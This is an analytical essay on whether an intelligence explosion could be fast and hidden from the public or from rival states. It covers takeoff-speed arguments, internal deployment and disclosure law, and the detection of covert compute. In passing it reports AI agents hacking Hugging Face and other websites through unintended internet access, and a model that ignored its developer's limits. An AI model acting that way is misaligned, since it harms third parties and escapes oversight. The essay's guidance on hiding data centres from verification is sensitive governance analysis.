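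He repeated the objection in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A system that was good at innovation in general would need thousands of good parts, he wrote, and there is no single place to improve them all. He compared Bostrom's scenario to that of someone in the year 1000 who heard that industry was coming and imagined a blacksmith forging it alone and threatening the town with it. He could recall no choice of overall design from his nine years as an AI researcher that had made a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

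AI has since developed in a way neither of them quite described. Modern language models gained many abilities at once from one general design and a lot of training, which doesn't fit well with Hanson's picture of thousands of separately improved parts. But companies got there through years of steadily larger models and many small refinements, and no program suddenly rewrote itself into something far better. The small project Hanson described is also out of date. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

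The hardware argument has changed the most. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that researchers with a promising system would already be running it on nearly all the hardware they could get, leaving little for a sudden expansion. This describes how companies train models today fairly well, but they also have huge numbers of chips serving customers, which they could move to research within days or less. On the day a company finished the first model that could do all of its research, it could have millions of copies at work. This would suddenly increase the supply of labour, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

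Bostrom had also suggested that the range from a dull person to a genius might be narrow compared with the range of possible minds, so an AI could pass through it quickly. The 2018 essay argues that the time needed also depends on how fast the AI improves, which this comparison leaves out. A commenter reasonably objected that a narrower range would usually take less time to cross. Even so, we can't infer from the comparison whether to expect hours or years.

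### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden jump in AI capability. He argued that somebody will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. People will use inferior versions of a valuable technology as soon as they work at all, so the slightly worse AIs will already have changed the world by the time the best one arrives. He expected the gap between the two to last years.

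He applies this to missing insights as well. In passages quoted in the comments under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, he writes that when an important technology depended on a key insight, people had almost always found the insight long before they needed it, or had found a weak form and improved it over many years. He grants that a machine-learning system often goes from useless to excellent within days of training. But he considers this weak evidence about takeoff, because the new system should be compared with the one somebody finished training a few months earlier.

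Christiano didn't think evolution was a close parallel either. Apes weren't selected for their ability to do science, so that ability could appear suddenly once other changes had made it possible. AI companies aim directly at useful abilities and would notice a weak version of one. This answer is good but incomplete, because companies can pursue only the abilities they think to test for.

To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, many times the recent rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest world economic growth in history.

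Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past periods of growth that would have failed a similar test with longer intervals. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one. World output probably hadn't doubled over the 24,000-year interval the test requires, though the records are sparse.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out a weakness in this test. AI could improve gradually and still make up too little of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it dominated. In an invented economy that produces 100 units a year, suppose AI accounts for 0.5. If AI's output grows tenfold every year and the rest stays constant, total output goes from 100 to 104.5, then 149.5, then 599.5. It roughly quadruples in the third year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. Christiano's definition would make this a fast takeoff,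 even though AI grew at a steady rate. People who watched only the economic statistics would get little warning.

### Jumps in other technologies

Christiano's claim that worse versions usually come first is partly a claim about history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technologies had jumped ahead of their past trends. The researchers collected records such as the longest bridge span or the fastest Atlantic crossing, worked out the earlier rate of progress, and measured how many years early each advance came. In their example, a technology that has been gaining two units a year goes from 600 units to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

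They counted an advance as a substantial discontinuity if it came more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large one if it came more than a hundred years ahead. They also judged, less formally, whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be convincing. In 38 trends they found 88 substantial discontinuities from 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and convincing, and these affected 12 of the trends.

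That rate is higher than the rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where they suspected a jump. They describe their figures as something like an upper bound. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also warns that much of the data is unreliable, though she expects the broad picture to hold.

The ten events on her list are:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
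- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missiles
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

Nuclear weapons are the most worrying precedent. Conventional explosives took about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and then the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them. Christiano called this probably the best counterexample to his view, but he thought it had special causes, such as the gap in nature between chemical and nuclear energy and the minimum amount of material needed for a chain reaction. Nobody knows of a similar gap in AI, but physicists didn't know about nuclear fission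 until a few years before the bomb.

The Atlantic flight is a more ordinary case and may be a better model for AI. Aircraft got faster and flew further year by year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. By then aircraft were so much faster than ships that one flight raised the record speed about fourfold. Gradual progress in range had produced a sudden jump in crossing speed. Grace says a person watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump from missiles in the same way.

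She also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of those changes. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon after.

The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and the error rate in an image-labeling contest, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Two trends are too few to settle much. A jump of a hundred years on a graph also doesn't mean the work behind it was quick. The Manhattan Project took years to build its first bomb.

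### Recent AI progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the scores behind its Capabilities Index, and anyone can apply the AI Impacts method to them. The scores used here run to December 2025. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, the best score rose by 10.6 points, or about 7 a year. The largest single step after GPT-4 came in December 2024, when o1 beat o1-mini's score by 5.9 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about ten months instead of three, so o1 arrived roughly seven months early.

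Seven months is far less than ten years, but a jump could be dangerous without reaching ten years. Ten years is a very demanding standard in such a fast-moving field, because meeting it would take a jump of about 70 points, more than the difference between LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, and the best model of late 2025.

The index instead shows a clear change of pace. Epoch finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to models trained to reason at length. METR finds that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is also a change of pace rather than a sudden jump.

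Other measures have changed much more abruptly, such as Anthropic's own count of the research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues note that METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

A small gain in reliability can produce a large rise in measures like these. If a project has 50 steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the project in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 61%. Ord points out that METR's measure, which resembles the average time between failures, could rise to infinity when a system merely stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

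So the steady index doesn't rule out a sudden change in what AI can do in practice. Seizing power would probably be a long project with many steps, and AI might go from almost always failing at it to usually succeeding with one new model. That model would have taken weeks or months to train, after earlier ones that could do most of the steps. But its makers might not know it could usually succeed until they tested it, and outsiders would know only if somebody told them.

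## Whether a company could keep it from the public

An AI company knows what its newest model can do before anyone outside does, and it doesn't have to release the model. If it used the model mainly for AI research, most of a takeoff could happen on computers that customers can't access.

### From training to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, usually comes into use in four steps:

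- The company trains the model over weeks or months and tests it.
- Staff start using it in their own work, which is internal deployment.
- Selected partners get limited access, often under strict conditions.
- The company releases the model, and anyone who pays can use it.

During training, outsiders may be able to see the data centre, but they can't tell from the building what its computers are working on. They learn most after release, when customers report what the model does, researchers test it and competitors compare it with their own.

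*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal deployment, in which a system already does useful work but only within the organisation that built it, produces none of these signals. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, without the refusals that the company trains into its public product. They may also let the system read private code, run programs and start training runs. The internal version can therefore be more dangerous than the public one, even if both come from the same model.

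### Why a company might wait, and why it might not

A company may hold a model back because it hasn't finished testing it, or because the model would help criminals. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was good at finding weaknesses in software, so the company first gave it to partners who could fix them. Withholding a model can also protect a research lead. Anthropic disclosed that it was keeping one model for its own use, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggested that the company might not want to speed up its competitors. The model might also have been too dangerous to release, or too specialised to be worth selling.

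The main reason to release a model is money. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It has also promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could probably afford to delay a model by some months.

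Publishing also helps companies recruit. Bostrom observes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers like to publish and build reputations, which gives companies a reason to be open even if they don't care about the public good.

These pressures push a company to sell a model, but it can keep a stronger one for its researchers. It has more reason to do so as AI gets better at research, because it might gain more from using its computers to run experiments than to serve customers. thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan has a strong reason to use its best model internally first.

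### Three degrees of secrecy

A company can keep three things from outsiders:

- **Existence:** outsiders don't know that there is a new model.
- **Capability:** they know about the model but not what it can do.
- **Methods:** they know roughly what it can do but not how the company built it.

Hiding what a model can do probably deprives others of the most warning. A government can be alarmed by a model's capabilities without knowing how it works, but it learns very little from knowing only that a company has another model.

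Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but did not conceal the model or its general abilities. METR added an early version to its public chart of AI abilities on 8 May 2026. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* said Anthropic had not released the model widely but was using it with partners to find and close security holes. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, says Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. With so many organisations using it, the model is hardly a secret, although most people couldn't test it themselves.

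Anthropic revealed less about the two internal models in its August risk report. According to thezvi, the company described Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and for internal use only. The published scores left it unclear how far ahead Model 2 was. It led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress, but on a test of how well AI could replace the company's own researchers it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guessed that for internal work the model was several releases ahead. The report described the situation on 15 July, so it was already out of date when it appeared.

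Anthropic trained two more models soon afterwards. The Indian Express reports that Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. METR publicly described both on 5 November, at most about three months after Model 3 finished training and two months after Model 4 did. METR's data also included a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians could check the proofs without having the model, but they couldn't find out what else it could do. Outsiders also knew about GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved its planned October release. OpenAI shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within the limits the company had set, according to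 a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The public therefore learned of a dangerous tendency in an unreleased model, but not how often the problem occurred or how serious it was.

In most of these cases, people knew that the model existed and had a rough idea of its abilities, while the company kept the details and methods to itself. A company can probably hide a model's existence for weeks or a few months, because it decides when to publish. Nobody has shown that a company could do so for a year or more. But the evidence is biased, since a completely hidden model would not be on the list. thezvi found Anthropic's risk report reassuring only on the assumption that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

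Even partial secrecy can mislead people about the speed of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, explains that the internal models don't fit the view that Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise not changed, though someone who looked only at public models could argue for it.

The public may also fail to notice a change that no one is hiding. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to someone standing by a road as one car passes at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. Both look very fast to the bystander, although the second is close to a world record. Few people follow AI closely enough to tell rapid progress from accelerating progress, and an AI that is much better at AI research may seem only slightly better at answering most people's questions.

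### What makes secrets hard to keep

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. If each of them knew a secret and independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 99.5%. If only 50 people knew, it would be about 5%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, but the example shows why a company with a dangerous secret would tell as few people as possible.

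Automation makes a project easier to keep secret. Work that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only a few dozen people to supervise AI systems, so fewer people could leak it to journalists. The AI systems can still expose a project through their actions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, but that kind of exposure isn't reliable. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, the AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, as thezvi recounts. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI.

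A company preparing to sell shares to the public has to describe its business and its risks to investors in a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it published the prospectus on 26 October. Reuters had already seen the draft and reported on it, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* says that the published version confirmed those reports. Bankers, lawyers and officials all handle a prospectus, so it is easier to leak than the test results of a secret model.

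In the October version, Anthropic warned that its use of AI in research might make its models advance faster than its safety work. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as quoted by thezvi. Eight days later it told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic might not have made these important disclosures so soon if it hadn't been selling shares.

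A company can warn investors only about what it knows. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so the company might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also told investors that a model's unexpected abilities might not become apparent until after deployment. Privately owned companies and government laboratories have no public shareholders to warn.

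Outside evaluators can look for things the company has missed or played down. METR did this with Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

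METR disagreed with Anthropic more seriously over the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. If METR is right, the public heard about the warning sign nearly four months late, even though Anthropic had published a long report on the subject in between.

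Anthropic could make redactions, but METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Terms like these let a company keep its methods secret while an evaluator warns the public. Their weakness is that METR was there only temporarily and by invitation.

Evaluators who worked inside a company permanently would be harder to avoid. Anthropic has committed to having them, and in a public statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish describes that commitment as separate from METR's study. How much they could reveal would depend on whether they could examine every model, including any the company hadn't told them about, and whether they could publish a warning without its permission. A company that had decided to seize power would presumably not let them in, or would remove them first, though their sudden departure would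 be a warning if people were paying attention.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both directly address internal deployment. Kwon and Casper describe nearly identical rules in the two laws for large frontier developers. Each developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, and every quarter it must send the regulator a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

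The two laws differ in other respects:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistle-blower protection | For employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
| Register of developers | None | Yes, with renewal every two years |

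The RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A company could obey both laws while the public knew nothing about its best model, because the quarterly summaries are confidential and developers have to publish a transparency report on a model only when they make it available to others. Regulators receive the summaries without the test data behind them, and neither law gives them a way to check the company's account. Neither law defines "extensive" use. California's protection for whistle-blowers applies to employees whose job involves the risk of safety incidents, so it may not cover an ordinary engineer who comes across something alarming.

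Kwon and Casper also think that the rules suit products better than systems that keep changing. A company could assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model might be much more capable, even if the company considered each change too small to report. During an intelligence explosion, a lot could also change between quarterly reports. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, software quality would rise more than tenfold between one report in month 14 and the next in month 17.

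In the European Union, the AI Act probably covers internal deployment too, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper argue that its exemption for scientific research shouldn't extend to building commercial models, but nobody has tested this. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess a model's risks throughout its life and report serious incidents, even if they never release it. But they only have to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities when they put it on the market. Until then, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

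A bill in the US Congress would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and if a system never left the company, they might have no reason to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

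President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which relies on the companies to police themselves. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might well discover a hidden model, but the accord is voluntary, so breaking it would not be illegal.

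### How secrecy affects the race

Greater openness would give others more warning, but it could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom analysed this trade-off in 2017, when most leading AI developers still published much of their research. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead.

In a close race, a team may lose its lead by being careful. In Bostrom's example, a team has a working AI but needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it, while its competitors are only weeks behind. The team could also lose its lead if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will take the risk. If each had an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do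 so would be 19% with two competitors and 88% with twenty.

Secrecy can give the front-runner time to be careful, but it also makes it easier for a small group to gain control of the technology. Bostrom thought one company was more likely to make a decisive discovery in algorithms than to obtain most of the world's computing power. If the company kept the discovery secret, its competitors couldn't catch up by copying it. Elon Musk used the danger of a small group controlling AI to justify founding OpenAI, arguing in 2015 that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible.

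Openness wouldn't always prevent a small group from taking control. Suppose powerful computers are already widespread and only one idea is missing. If everyone has published everything else, a handful of people might find that idea and reach superintelligence first. Without that sharing, every group would have to discover everything for itself, and a large organisation would have a much better chance than a small one.

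Bostrom leaned against openness about science and source code in the final stages, mainly because a leader in a close race would risk losing its lead if it paused. He was also less worried than Musk about a single centre of power, because he thought that in a world with many independent powers, one of them might eventually use a weapon against which there was no defence. People who fear a secret takeover more than a careless race could accept most of his analysis and still favour openness.

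He judged openness about safety methods and goals much more favourably. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it lets society prepare but can also encourage competitors to go faster. It would help a government see when and where to step in, whereas published code would spread the technology and make it harder to control. So there is a reasonable case for hiding methods while revealing what the models can do. Anthropic's reason for its redactions, that they would keep other developers from going faster, supports secrecy about methods but not about capabilities.

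Keeping methods secret doesn't seem to have given anyone a very long lead so far. According to eido-askayo, Anthropic expected in June that many other companies might have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A company might also tell its government things it keeps from everyone else. Bostrom mentions that developers might inform only selected audiences, such as technical experts. Somebody with the power to intervene might then have plenty of warning, even if the public had none.

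## Whether a project could be hidden from rival states

A project hidden from the public may still be known to rival states, which can photograph a company's data centres from space, follow its chip orders, recruit its engineers or break into its network. According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, one common objection to a covert project is that a government has less to gain from running one if foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway.

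A project is hard to hide from rival states if it needs its own enormous data centre. It is easier to hide if it is small or runs inside a data centre everybody already knows about. A rival that learns of a project might still badly misjudge how capable its AI is.

### The largest data centres

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The next largest are Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

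A government could build something bigger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers an American national project that draws 7,400 MW, about seven times as much as New Carlisle. It concludes that, for a while, chips would limit the project more than electricity would. But a project of that size could not go unnoticed.

Outsiders can also estimate the size of sites in countries that publish little. They usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* revised its estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, and from 184 MW of power to 170 MW. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The uncertainty may be larger than this small revision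 suggests. Epoch estimates power partly from the cooling equipment, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that actual cooling capacity can be as much as double or as little as half what its model predicts.

### Chips and money

A hidden project would need chips that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and probably will be for some years.

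Investigators can therefore start with chip production and trace where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. With further work, investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large ones.

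A state can mask its purchases by smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers made two separate estimates and combined them:

- They added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and for cases nobody had found. They guessed that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light, with a wide range around that figure.
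- They multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one probably sold.

The two estimates overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed.

Dealers in smuggled chips may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Large orders are also risky. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million purchase so big that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Still, the median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so a determined state can get many chips without leaving a clean record. Many of these chips may sit in data centres that foreign analysts know about, and a government that wanted to hide the chips would also have to hide the building.

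### Electricity and cooling

A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). A data centre also draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Anyone with access to a utility's records could look for that pattern.

The state could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a military reactor could supply a site of this size. A state could also put the computers inside a steelworks or disguise them as a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites, some drawing up to 500 MW. Hiding the power use gets easier over time, because each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous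 year's. After three years, the same 130 MW would support about four times as much computing.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what the cooling would look like from outside at different sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | about 335 to 1,325 |
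| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | about 10,000 to 30,000 |

Computers equivalent to 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so one that does stands out. In a test, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) think infrared images are especially promising, because they can show the heat even when the building looks ordinary.

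But choosing which pictures to examine in a country the size of China is harder than recognising a data centre in one of them. Epoch warns, in the passage 404 Media quotes, that it may overlook sites below 100 MW because no news report, rumour or database mentions them. An intelligence service has better images and more staff, but it also has to search for sites that somebody is trying to hide.

### People and network traffic

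Rivals can detect a secret project when specialists disappear from public work. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin about it. The same inference would be harder to make about AI today, because the leading companies already leave much of their research unpublished. A state could also keep its best-known researchers in their public jobs and give the secret work to others, though the project would lose some talent.

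Network traffic may reveal a project that uses several sites. If a state split 100,000 H100s among 20 buildings, each building would draw only about 6.5 MW, which is below the level where Clymer's program worked. But the buildings would have to exchange a lot of data during training, and encryption would hide the content of that data but not the amount. A single site needs far less outside traffic, so the state has to choose between one large building and heavy traffic between small ones. New training methods that need less communication would make a split project easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten give no size at which signals intelligence would fail, because that size depends on how well the project hides its signals.

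### How large a project could stay hidden

Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They expect the search for large data centres to take days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar detection limit of 10,000 if nobody is trying to conceal the site. If somebody is, they can't rule out that a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 would go undetected, though they expect sites near the upper end to be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 comes from one analysis of public data.

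A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been among the largest in the world in September 2024, when Colossus 1 reached that size. The computing power of the largest public site has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. If a secret site started with a tenth as much and never grew, it would have an eightieth as much after 21 months. Secrecy makes growth difficult, because each chip delivery and building extension creates another chance of discovery.

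A state might also try to hide a data center under the sea or in a disused mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely hard underwater, and underwater microphones might pick up the repair work. Computers in a mine would be much easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

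In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The group also estimated how much computing power China could secretly keep. According to the estimate, as quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, far more than at the hidden sites above, because the world has many more chips by that point in the scenario.

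Inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A secret project using the other 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough.

These figures assume that American officials carry out the deal competently, inspectors watch the chip factories, and both countries hold back progress in algorithms, so that cheats have fewer advances to copy. None of this is true today. Without a deal, a state could put far more than 1.5% of the world's chips into a secret project and use everything other researchers publish. The smuggling estimate is twice Plan A's estimate of the share that would go missing, though many smuggled chips may be easy to find. One reader of the group's blog objected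 that China might gain from cheating even if the project failed, because the deal would slow America down anyway.

Several research groups have studied how to detect cheating on such a deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, through whistle-blowing, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

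Technical methods for detecting a secret project need a lot more research before a state could trust them against a determined cheat. Methods that rely on people, such as whistle-blower programmes, could start sooner, but how well such a programme works depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and automation could keep that number small.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also describes workable approaches to verification and argues that research done now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Koopmanschap and Barten list its methods for finding hidden sites, which include satellites, aircraft, electricity records, whistle-blowers and interviews. Most of these methods yield less evidence when a project is smaller.

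### The AI in a basement

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how small the successful project could be. He thought some routes, such as copying a human brain into a computer, would need large, well-funded programmes. He was less sure about AI. Building it might take a huge effort, but the last important idea might also come from a small group, or even a lone hacker, who put together decades of other people's work.

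Bostrom noted that in 2014 intelligence agencies didn't seem to be looking for promising AI projects, probably because few people thought superintelligence was close. He expected them to start once leading scientists took the prospect seriously, and to watch the most capable researchers, whom they could track through papers and talks. He also thought a government would probably try to take over any project on its territory that seemed close to success. Many leading scientists now take the prospect seriously, so it would be surprising if the agencies still weren't looking.

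The small project Bostrom imagined has become less likely in one respect, because frontier AI has turned out to need a lot of computing power. A group in a basement would have to use computers much more efficiently, steal a finished model or rent computers from someone else.

Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power a hidden project needs. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, as in the worked example from Chan and colleagues, training the same model will take a tenth of the computing power after about 15 months. Suppose a company needs a million H100-equivalents to train a model today. If the trend lasted long enough and the improvements worked equally well at small scale, a hidden site with 10,000 could train an equally good model about two and a half years from now, and a container with 100 could do so about five years from now.

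The group in the basement would then be five years behind, and the companies with large data centres would have used the same improvements to build something much better. To overtake them, the small group would need a discovery that nobody else had. In a comment on Bostrom's book, Grace noted that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. A hidden group and its rivals both get much of that improvement without having to do the work themselves.

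Falling costs are still a serious problem for detection. If a fixed level of ability is enough to do enormous damage, more groups can reach it every year, and the sites they need get harder to find. Astral Codex Ten warns that agreements like Plan A become impossible to enforce once somebody can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers.

Stolen model weights would save the group most of that wait. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the group could start with an AI as good as the victim's. Keeping up with the victim would be harder. By the calculation that gives OpenAI about 20 million AI researchers, a group with a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's computing power would have about 2,000. That's still a large research staff, but it would have very few computers for experiments.

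Theft may not be the hardest part for a rival state. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, judged that foreign powers had probably already penetrated the leading American developers, after examining security from hardware suppliers to staff and the stray signals that equipment gives off. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting model weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security.

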